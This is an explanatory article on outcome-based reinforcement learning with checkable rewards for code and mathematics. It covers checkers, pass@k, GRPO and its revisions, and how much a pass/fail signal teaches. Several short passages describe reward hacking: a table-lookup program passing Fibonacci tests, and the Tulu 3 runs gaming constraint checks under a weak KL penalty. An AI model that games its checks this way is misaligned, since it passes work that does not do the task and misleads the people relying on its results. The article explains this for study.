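# Outcome-based training for code, games and mathematics, and why clear targets make it effective

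## Training a model on results that can be checked

Outcome-based training is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical reward. It rewards an AI system for the result it produces, regardless of the steps that led to it. The system attempts a task many times, an automatic test marks each attempt as a success or failure, and a learning algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Researchers have applied the method to board games for decades, because the rules determine who has won. Since late 2024, developers have also made it a central stage in training language models, mostly for mathematics and programming, where an answer key or a set of software tests can check the result.

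### One problem, eight attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert illustrates the method with the problem of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77.

The model being trained is called the *policy*, which means a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A language model may write two different solutions to the same question because it draws each one at random, piece by piece. One complete solution is an *attempt* (research papers often call this a "rollout"), and the model before this training began is the *base model*.

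Suppose the policy makes eight attempts. Three count 1 as a prime and get 78. One forgets the 2 and gets 75. The other four reach 77. Two of these list the primes correctly and add them up. Another counts 9 as a prime and leaves out 2 and 7, but the errors cancel. The last does everything right but gives its answer in words, as "seventy-seven".

The *checker* (called a "verifier" in the literature) is the procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For a question like this one, it can be a few lines of code. The policy has to put its final answer in a box, and the code extracts the contents with a pattern search and compares them with 77. The *reward* is the number that training is designed to increase, here 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Three attempts get 1 and five get 0, including the answer written in words, which the code does not match with 77.

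The learning algorithm then changes the policy's internal parameters slightly, making the three rewarded attempts more probable and the other five less so. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, does this by comparing each attempt with the others at the same problem. The policy makes fresh attempts at this problem and thousands more, and the cycle repeats, often over the same questions. In experiments for *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for training language models, the policy went through a set of 7,473 school mathematics problems about 13 times. No step of the procedure includes the rule that 1 is not a prime, but solutions that count 1 as a prime become rarer because they earn no reward.

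Two of the eight marks look wrong. The attempt that ended in "seventy-seven" was correct but got 0, which makes it a *false negative*. The attempt with the bogus prime got 1, and whether that is a *false positive*, a wrong attempt that the checker accepts, depends on the designer's goal. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, treat this goal as a choice that comes before any measurement. The checker made a mistake if the goal is valid reasoning, but not if it is just the right number. Code gives clearer cases. In Lambert's second illustration, the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the tests use three inputs, 0, 1 and 10. A program that just looks up the three expected outputs in a table would pass all three tests without being able to compute anything.

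Two measures of success recur throughout the research. *Pass@1* is the probability that a single attempt is correct, which averaged over many problems is ordinary accuracy. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a checker that makes no errors, the average reward equals pass@1, so pass@1 is what the training directly pushes up. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

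$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

A model's pass@1 and pass@k can differ widely. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. One problem printed in the paper had a single-attempt success rate of 0.5%, which implies about a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. So pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k for large k is closer to a measure of which problems it can solve at all.

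Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k} .$$

For the prime-number question, the checker marked 3 of 8 attempts correct, so n is 8, c is 3, and pass@2 is $1-10/28$, or about 0.64. Putting $3/8$ into the simpler formula gives 0.61. That formula's results are too low on average, so Chen and colleagues use the longer one, with 200 attempts per problem.

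### Where the reward comes from

A fixed checker scores an output by its result, whereas the more usual practice is to train a model to reproduce reference texts. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017), which trained a model to turn questions into database queries, gives an example. A query for males older than 18 can test age first or gender first, and both versions return the same people. Training on a reference text would penalise whichever version does not match it word for word, while running both queries shows that they are equally good.

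*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fields where such a check is available: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with an entry in a database, and games. Nobody needs to know the solution in advance. The Fibonacci tests accept any program that returns the right numbers, however it is written, and a checker for a chess game needs only the rules. About half of the training problems in *Tulu 3* were instructions with constraints on the reply, each with a small program to test whether the reply met them.

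Plenty of tasks offer nothing of the kind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, mention a robot that is to scramble an egg: it is not clear what formula over the robot's sensors would express success. Their remedy was a *learned reward model*, a neural network that predicts human judgments and stands in for the missing checker. It works as follows. The policy acts, in their case in video games and simulated robotics. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, one or two seconds each, and says which is better. The network assigns each clip a total reward, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and training fits these numbers so that

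$$P(\text{person prefers clip 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

matches the choices that people made. A lead of one unit corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. The policy then trains on the network's predictions, which cost almost nothing, while the people go on supplying comparisons in the background. Between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks. Developers of language models do the same with pairs of written replies. If the request is to explain opportunity cost in economics, to take Lambert's example, someone has to weigh clarity and completeness, and no string comparison will do that.

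*Process supervision* gives feedback on the individual steps of an attempt. It would have caught the 9 in the list of primes. It would also have shown where the attempts that ended in 78 went wrong, which a reward of 0 does not. But grading steps takes more labour than grading answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) could grade final answers automatically but saw no simple way to do the same for steps, so they hired people to read solutions line by line and mark each line positive, negative or neutral. Their training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

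These three approaches differ in whether they judge the result or the steps and, separately, in whether a fixed rule or a model of somebody's opinion does the judging. Lightman and colleagues used their step labels to train a network that predicts such labels, so their process supervision also uses a learned reward model. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical comparison, observes that training on human preferences usually counts as outcome supervision, since people compare whole outputs rather than single steps. The training that has worked so well for games, mathematics and code judges the result by a fixed rule.

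### What makes a target clear

For this kind of training, a target is clear if its designers set the criterion before training starts, the same output always gets the same mark, and the marking doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. "The boxed number equals 77" and winning at backgammon are clear targets, but "a good explanation of opportunity cost" is not.

The second condition does not exclude every learned reward model, because one whose training has stopped also gives the same output the same score every time. But such a model has no criterion independent of the sample of opinions it was fitted to. In the set-up of Christiano and colleagues, the reward model also keeps changing, because new comparisons arrive while the policy trains. Language models that judge answers against a reference are a borderline case. Gupta and Joshi count them among the checkers now in use, but the models' verdicts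 are hard to distinguish from opinions.

Opinion enters earlier, when someone picks the problems, writes the answer key and chooses the tests, so even a perfectly clear target can differ from what its designer wanted. Zhong and colleagues give an example from databases. A query that counts names and one that counts social security numbers will return the same figure on many tables, though only one of them answers the question, and a checker that looks only at the figure accepts both. A policy that earns reward through such a gap, without doing the intended task, is *reward hacking*. A checker can also reject correct answers. One that compares strings will always reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* leaves out these false negatives when it says that the only remaining way for a fixed checker to fail is by passing incorrect solutions.

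### From matchboxes to reasoning models

This kind of training predates the computers now used for it. In 1961 Donald Michie, a British researcher without ready access to a computer, built a noughts-and-crosses player from 304 matchboxes, one for each position, with coloured beads inside to represent the possible moves. He drew a bead at random to choose each move. After a win he returned the beads to their boxes with three more of the same colour, and after a loss he kept them out. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a similar method for training a neural network, which played both sides of a backgammon game, starting from random play, and received a final reward according to who won. Given only the raw board as input, it reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. A later version, which also had hand-designed features as input, lost a 40-game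 session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Tesauro thought board games were a good testing ground partly because their measures of performance are "clear-cut and well defined". *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero extended this kind of self-play to Go, chess and shogi with one general algorithm.

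Code came next, and the first results were modest. Zhong and colleagues gave their model −2 for an invalid query, −1 for a wrong result and +1 for a right one. Their system returned the correct result on 59.4% of test questions, against 35.9% for the best earlier system, but a version without reinforcement learning reached 57.1%, so reinforcement learning added only about two points. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, applied the idea to a pretrained language model that wrote Python. A program scored −1 if it would not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test and +1 if it passed every test.

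The current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from the *Tulu 3* recipe of November 2024. Its developers took the existing procedure for training on human preferences and replaced the learned reward model with a checking function. The function gave a reward of 10 for a correct reply and 0 for any other, on roughly 30,000 problems. *Tulu 3* describes this as a simplified form of earlier work, and Lambert, who was part of the team, says they had originally planned to call it "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The final name fits better because many checkable tasks have no single true answer to compare with. OpenAI had released o1 before *Tulu 3* appeared, and Lambert counts o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the first models to use this kind of training successfully. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) spread the method by describing how the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model to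 reason with rewards for correct final answers. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models for 2025 alone, and according to Gupta and Joshi, RLVR now underlies most of the reasoning models that developers release openly.

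## How a pass or fail changes the model

The rule "make rewarded attempts more probable" has an exact mathematical form, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 as the REINFORCE algorithm. Most outcome-based methods now used to train language models are variations on it.

### The gradient of a success rate

Take a single problem. Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that the policy, with internal parameters $\theta$, produces the attempt $y$, and $R(y)$ for the reward, 1 or 0. The probability of success is the total probability of all the attempts that pass, which is also the expected reward:

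$$p(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y).$$

Training needs the gradient of $p$, the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, because a small step along the gradient raises $p$. The reward $R(y)$ does not depend on $\theta$. New parameters change how often the policy writes a given solution, but not whether that solution passes. So

$$\nabla p=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y).$$

Nobody can add up this sum, since it runs over every text the model could write. But the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\nabla\pi$ can be replaced by $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$:

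$$\nabla p=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own attempts, so we can estimate it by sampling some attempts, multiplying each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and taking the mean. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that ordinary training on reference texts uses the same quantity, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$. With a 0/1 reward, the model in effect trains on its own passing attempts as if they were reference texts.

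The checker's result enters this formula only as a number, and the only derivatives needed are those of the policy, a neural network that standard software can differentiate. The reward can therefore come from a compiler, a game engine or a proof assistant (a program that checks formally written proofs), even though none of these has a useful derivative. A program, for example, either compiles or doesn't, so there is no slope between the two for an algorithm to follow.

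A one-parameter example illustrates the formula. Suppose the policy can give only two answers, and gives the right one with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is then $1-p$ for the right answer and $-p$ for the wrong one. If the right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0, the average of reward times slope at $p=0.25$ is $0.25\times1\times0.75=0.1875$. This equals $p(1-p)$, the slope of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ at that point.

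### Comparing attempts with one another

In this form failures contribute nothing, and estimates from a few attempts scatter widely. The usual remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the *baseline*, from every reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, show in an appendix. The subtraction alters the average by $b$ times

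$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla 1=0,$$

since probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The one condition is that $b$ must not depend on the attempt whose reward it reduces. In the two-answer example, a baseline of 0.25 leaves the average at 0.1875 but cuts the variance of a single-attempt estimate from 0.105 to 0.047.

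A reward minus its baseline is the simplest form of an *advantage*, a measure of how much better an attempt did than the average it is compared with. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm before GRPO, gets its baseline from a second neural network that predicts the reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, dropped it to save memory and computation. GRPO makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem and uses their average reward. It also divides by the group's standard deviation:

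$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If 2 of 8 attempts pass, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}$, or 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433=+1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. The algorithm applies an attempt's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in that attempt, in both good and bad steps. *DeepSeekMath* made 64 attempts per question and scored them with a learned reward model, but the formula also works with a fixed checker.

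The group average does break the condition on baselines slightly, because it includes the attempt's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the effect is harmless. It shrinks every advantage by the factor $(G-1)/G$, here 7/8, and a slightly larger step size makes up for that. They also proved that if $k$ of $G$ attempts pass, the group's whole contribution to the update is

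$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the passing and the failing attempts. The direction leads from the failures towards the passes. The multiplier $\sigma$ is the same standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Without that division, the multiplier would be $\sigma^2$.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Multiplier in GRPO | Multiplier without the division |
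|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

When all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick calculated that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates.

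### Clipping, the KL penalty and two revisions

Generating attempts takes a lot of compute, so trainers often make several updates with the same batch. After the first update, the attempts come from a slightly outdated policy. GRPO therefore multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. *Clipping* limits how far a single batch can move the policy. Once the ratio has moved more than a set distance from 1, usually 0.2, in the direction that the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the gradient. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

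The *KL penalty* (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) keeps the policy close to a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It subtracts from the objective a constant $\beta$ times the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the policy's attempts. This average is zero if the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The penalty comes from training on human preferences, where the learned reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was fitted to. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based checker avoids this problem, and they leave the penalty out. Some tasks may still need the penalty. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, notes that the *Tulu 3* team saw reward hacking on checkable constraints when the penalty was weak.

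Liu and colleagues also found two biases in GRPO, and their corrected version is known as Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". One bias arises because GRPO averages over the tokens within each attempt before it averages over attempts. If a failure has an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.0058 when the attempt has 100 tokens, but only 0.00058 when it has 1,000. This pushes the policy towards long wrong answers, while among passing attempts it favours short ones. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the attempt's length. In a comparison on competition mathematics with a small Qwen2.5 model, GRPO's outputs kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth and wrote much shorter wrong answers, without losing accuracy. Some of the growth in length that many researchers had read as a sign of emerging reasoning skill therefore seems to be an artefact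 of dividing by length. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they listed.

The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, a step Dr. GRPO also drops. The division narrows the gap between lopsided groups and evenly split ones. A group split 7–1 has 66% of an even group's multiplier in GRPO and 44% in Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, explains the problem as GRPO putting the most emphasis on problems that are almost decided, such as a 7–1 group. The table shows that this is only half right. The odd one out in such a group does get a very large advantage, 2.65 against 1.00 in an even split, but the other seven get small ones, and the group's multiplier is still lower than an even group's.

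*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, started from a plain GRPO run that scored 30% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, and reached 50% with the same base model. Like Dr. GRPO it has no KL penalty. Its changes, with the score after each, were:

- It ignored attempts that hit the length limit, where the plain run had marked them as failures (36%).
- It raised the upper clipping distance from 0.2 to 0.28 (38%). At 0.2, clipping sets in for a token with a probability of 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. Unusual continuations therefore have little room to grow, and the policy's attempts become nearly identical.
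- It added a penalty that increases as an attempt nears the length limit (41%).
- It gave every token equal weight, so that long attempts count for more (42%).
- It discarded unanimous groups and sampled further problems until the batch was full (50%).

The last change brought the largest gain, although each change's share might have been different if they had been added in another order. Discarding groups whose attempts all pass or all fail does not alter the average direction of training, because those groups would have contributed zero, but it stops the useful part of each batch from shrinking. The advantages in the remaining groups are still not quite right. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, groups of eight with at least one pass have an average success rate of about 15%, so a correct attempt looks less exceptional than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026)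 analyses this error and proves that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove it.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training choices like these. Results were similar whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or by nothing. Leaving out unanimous groups raised the ceiling, the level at which performance would eventually flatten out. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision also raised the estimated ceiling, from a success rate of 0.52 to 0.61. Most of the other choices affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling but hardly moved the ceiling.

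### Imitating only the successes

A simpler method doesn't compute advantages. The trainer samples attempts, discards the failures, and trains the model to reproduce the rest as if they were reference texts. STaR (2022) did this with a model's own worked solutions, and Lambert describes it as an approximation to the policy gradient.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, makes the relation exact. Among passing attempts only, the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is the policy gradient divided by the success rate:

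$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\big|\,R(y)=1\big]=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p .$$

The first step of imitating successful attempts points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step but is longer. The two methods therefore differ only in step size if the trainer collects fresh attempts after every step. They diverge when the trainer takes many steps on one batch, and imitation then moves the model towards a fixed target, the old policy's behaviour when it succeeded.

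Since $\nabla p/p$ is the gradient of $\log p$, imitation on a single problem performs gradient ascent on $\log p$, while REINFORCE does so on $p$. For large groups, GRPO does so on $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Davis and Recht derive all three objectives and stress that they differ little, because each increases with $p$ and so they share an optimum on any one problem. However, they weight problems differently. At a success rate of 50%, a small gain in $p$ has weight 1 under REINFORCE and 2 under the other two. At 1%, it has weight 1 under REINFORCE, about 10 under GRPO and 100 under imitation. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer another objective to $p$ itself.

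Russo also proved that imitation, if carried out exactly, cannot lower the success rate. To a first approximation, it gives the largest improvement possible within a limit on how far the policy may move. That limit is determined by how much the chance of success varies with the policy's choices, so if it varies little, the policy hardly changes. In Russo's example, a policy picks at random between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The better option makes up 50.5% of the successes, so imitation picks it 50.5% of the time, and the overall success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%. Always picking the better option would have raised it to 50.5%.

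That example depends on luck in the outcome, as in a dice game. When a language model answers a question and the checker always gives the same text the same mark, a model that imitated its passing attempts exactly would always pass, so its success rate on that question would jump to 100%. Real training falls well short of this because it works from a handful of samples and the model uses the same parameters for every problem.

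### What the theory guarantees

Mroueh asked where GRPO ends up if it runs for many rounds. The analysis assumes a 0/1 reward, no clipping, and a KL penalty towards a reference policy that is also the starting point. It also assumes that each round finds the best of all possible policies, not just those a given network can represent, and that the reference policy's success probability $p_{\text{ref}}$ on the problem is neither 0 nor 1. The success probability after round $n$ then satisfies

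$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so the odds of success are better than the reference policy's after every round, and any value at which the process settles must be higher than $p_{\text{ref}}$. With $p_{\text{ref}}=0.25$ and $\beta=1$, the first round multiplies the odds by about 10 and brings the success probability to 77%. With $\beta=5$, a stronger penalty, it gets to 35%.

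The theorem does not guarantee steady progress. For some settings the sequence never settles, and Mroueh gives an example that starts from a success probability of 0.001. The theorem also does not cover problems that the policy never solves, where $p$ stays at zero. Mroueh also trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems, and its average success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Its success rate hardly changed on questions it had never solved at the start. The theorem does not account for the gain on test questions, because it treats each problem separately and does not apply to problems outside the training set.

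All these results concern the probability that the checker accepts an attempt. The derivations don't depend on $R(y)=1$ meaning that $y$ is correct, so they also hold for a flawed checker. In the prime-number problem, the solution whose two errors cancelled gets the same positive advantage as the sound solutions, and the correct answer written in words gets a negative advantage.

Russo gives an example in which the test for success differs from the real goal. A policy chooses at random among 100 options and should maximise its average payoff. One option reliably pays about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5, with payoffs that tend to be close to 0 or 1. A payoff counts as a success if it exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is moderately high, imitating the successes works better than using the actual payoff as the reward, because the good option exceeds the threshold far more often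 than the others do. If the threshold is very high, the other options exceed it more often than the good one does, and the average payoff falls below its starting value.

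## How much one result teaches, and which steps get the credit

A model may write several thousand words to reach an answer, and outcome-based training gives the whole response a single score. GRPO then applies the same advantage to every token. This seems wasteful, since a teacher who read the whole solution could say much more than "right" or "wrong".

### At most one bit per attempt

Information theory puts a number on the waste. If an attempt passes with probability $p$, its mark carries on average

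$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A problem that the policy solves half the time yields 1 bit per attempt, the most that a pass/fail mark can carry. A problem that it solves 1% of the time yields about 0.08 bits, because a failure is almost certain beforehand. A pass on such a problem is worth a lot, $\log_2 100$ or 6.6 bits, but it comes only once in a hundred attempts. The formula is symmetrical, so a problem with a 99% success rate also yields 0.08 bits.

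The formula does not include the length of the attempt, so the information per word shrinks as solutions get longer. Written feedback can carry far more information. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) puts the ceiling for a comment of 1,024 tokens at about 17,600 bits, because each token is one of roughly 150,000 and so carries up to 17.2 bits. This ceiling does not measure how much a comment teaches. A real comment carries much less, because most possible strings of 1,024 tokens are gibberish.

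### Problems of middling difficulty

Another reason to avoid very hard problems with GRPO is that a group whose attempts all fail contributes nothing. At a 1% success rate, only about 15% of 16-attempt groups ($1-0.99^{16}$) contain at least one success.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts include both a pass and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 99% |
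| 10% | 0.47 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.6% |

Trainers therefore look for problems that the policy solves sometimes. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites several methods that filter problems by difficulty during training, as well as a controlled experiment from 2025 in which training helped most on problems just beyond what the model could already do. Whether a problem is too hard depends on the model. In the paper's own tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained only on multiplying pairs of five-digit numbers stayed at zero accuracy for all 1,000 updates, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned the task.

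If training works only on problems of middling difficulty, it is not obvious how a model ever learns the hard ones. Huang and colleagues studied this in a simplified setting. The model gets a starting state and a list of $L$ operations, and has to apply them in order. It can already carry out any single operation, but it has to learn which one to look up at each step, and it earns a reward only if the final state is right. Let $\Delta$ be the probability that the model gives the correct next state, minus the probability that it gives an arbitrary wrong one. Then, apart from lucky guesses, the success rate is about $\Delta^L$, and the gradient is proportional to

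$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta).$$

The first factor makes long problems almost impossible to learn from at the start. With $\Delta=0.8$, it is 0.33 for five steps and about 0.00004 for 45. The second factor shrinks once the model can reliably solve problems of a given length. The product is largest at $\Delta=L/(L+1)$, where the success rate is about 40% for five steps and 37% for 45. So the model learns most from problems of medium difficulty here too, although this calculation does not involve groups or entropy.

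Problems of every length use the same look-up skill, so practice on short ones also raises $\Delta$ on longer ones, until the model begins to solve some of those. Huang and colleagues call this an *implicit curriculum*, because the model learns the problems from easy to hard even though they arrive in random order. Progress is smooth if each length is only a few times the previous one, because the shorter problems still supply a gradient when the model starts to solve the longer ones. If the gap is wide, the model nearly masters the shorter problems before it can solve the longer ones. $1-\Delta$ is then tiny for the shorter problems, so they supply little gradient, and performance stays on a long plateau before suddenly improving.

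Their experiments fit this account. In a small model of the theory, training on a mixture of problems with 5, 15 and 45 steps produced steady progress from one length to the next, but with only 5 and 35 steps, success at 35 steps stayed near zero. Multiplication showed the same pattern. When the training set had narrow gaps (for the smaller model, every length from three to nine digits), accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the length below it. With wide gaps (three, six and nine digits), progress stalled between lengths and accuracy on the hardest problems stayed at zero.

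In these experiments, hard problems differ from easy ones only in length, and the theory assumes that the model has already mastered each step. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real problems may also be hard because they need rare skills that the model may never learn from practicing on easier ones.

### What thirteen numbers can learn

A small amount of information can still be enough if all of it is relevant. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, an essay from July 2026, argues this by comparing the reward with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Pretraining supplies vastly more bits, but most of them concern wording that nobody needs the model to predict. The reward supplies one bit about what the trainer wants, and according to the essay "that bit is all signal". This is slightly overstated, because checkers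 make mistakes and faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer.

The prime-number problem shows how training with one mark per attempt can make a specific mistake rarer. Suppose that 40% of the attempts count 1 as a prime and that 5% of these pass anyway, while 60% of the other attempts pass. The overall pass rate is then 38%. Relative to that average, attempts with the mistake have a mean advantage of −0.33 and attempts without it +0.22, so the mistake becomes rarer. A habit that doesn't affect the result, such as listing the primes in a column, has a mean advantage of zero, so the increases and decreases in its frequency cancel over many attempts. By contrast, a model that learns to reproduce reference solutions has to learn the layout along with the arithmetic, because nothing in the text marks which of the two matters.

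Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues reasoned in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) that if this is right, reinforcement learning should need to change much less of the model than imitation does. They froze all 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a small correction to its weight matrices. The correction consists of fixed random patterns, and training adjusts only the strength of each. Because the matrices share these strengths, training can adjust as few as 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes.

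The model was trained on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school word problems, and tested on held-out ones. GRPO raised its accuracy from 76% to 91% with 13 trainable numbers, and to 95% with 120. Training it to imitate reference solutions reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and worked best with at least a million. The GRPO run went through the problems three times with four attempts at each, or about 90,000 attempts. Each attempt's right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, so the marks carried at most about 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. That is very little for training a language model, but over 400 times what the 13 numbers can store.

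Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library for training language models, recommends small add-on modules for reinforcement learning because each attempt supplies only about one bit of information.

Thirteen numbers cannot hold much arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers. Their results leave several doubts about how far the finding extends:

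- The starting point is uncertain. In a second comparison, which takes its baselines from another study, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers brings it to 91.8%. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore come from the test set-up. The average over six mathematics benchmarks in that comparison does rise more, from 40.3% to 50.1%, against 55.2% when all parameters are trained.
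- Qwen models respond unusually well. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable numbers for the same performance and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.
- The imitation runs used solutions that the model had not written itself. Imitating its own passing attempts is close to REINFORCE, as Russo proved, so the 83% is evidence about copying other people's solutions and not about imitation in general.
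- All the tests were in mathematics.

### The price of not marking the steps

Averaging over attempts eventually separates good steps from bad ones, but grading each step directly might do so with far less data. Theorists disagree about how much less, largely because they make different assumptions.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* considers a learner with a fixed collection of attempts. Each attempt has $n$ steps and comes with a total score, which is the sum of hidden scores for the steps. The learner looks for step scores whose sums best match the recorded totals, and then trains as if somebody had supplied those scores. With $N$ attempts, the error that this adds is at most of the order of

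$$n^{3/2}\sqrt{C/N},$$

so the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps. $C$ measures *coverage*: how many times more often the new policy takes some action in some situation than the policy that produced the data. Suppose that policy chose at random between two options at each of 20 steps, and that the choices do not affect which situations come later. Then $C$ is at most 2. A cruder argument would use the same ratio for whole attempts, which can reach $2^{20}$, about a million.

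Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how many extra attempts a learner needs without step scores. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, a learner given only totals needs on the order of $n^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. With step scores, the known lower bound is $n^3/\varepsilon^2$. Ren and Xie conclude that lacking step scores increases the number of attempts needed by a factor of $n$, although the true gap could be smaller because $n^3/\varepsilon^2$ is only a lower bound.

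Both results depend on the total being a sum. Ren and Xie also proved that if an attempt scores 1 only when every step succeeds, the learner may need on the order of $2^n$ attempts, even with good coverage. When the data comes from choosing randomly between two options at each step, only one attempt in $2^n$ gets every step right, so almost every label is 0. A long calculation marked right or wrong is closer to this case than to a sum. Good coverage is also hard to get for language models. If the "situation" is the entire text so far, two attempts rarely share a situation, and by the last token $C$ is as large as the ratio for whole attempts.

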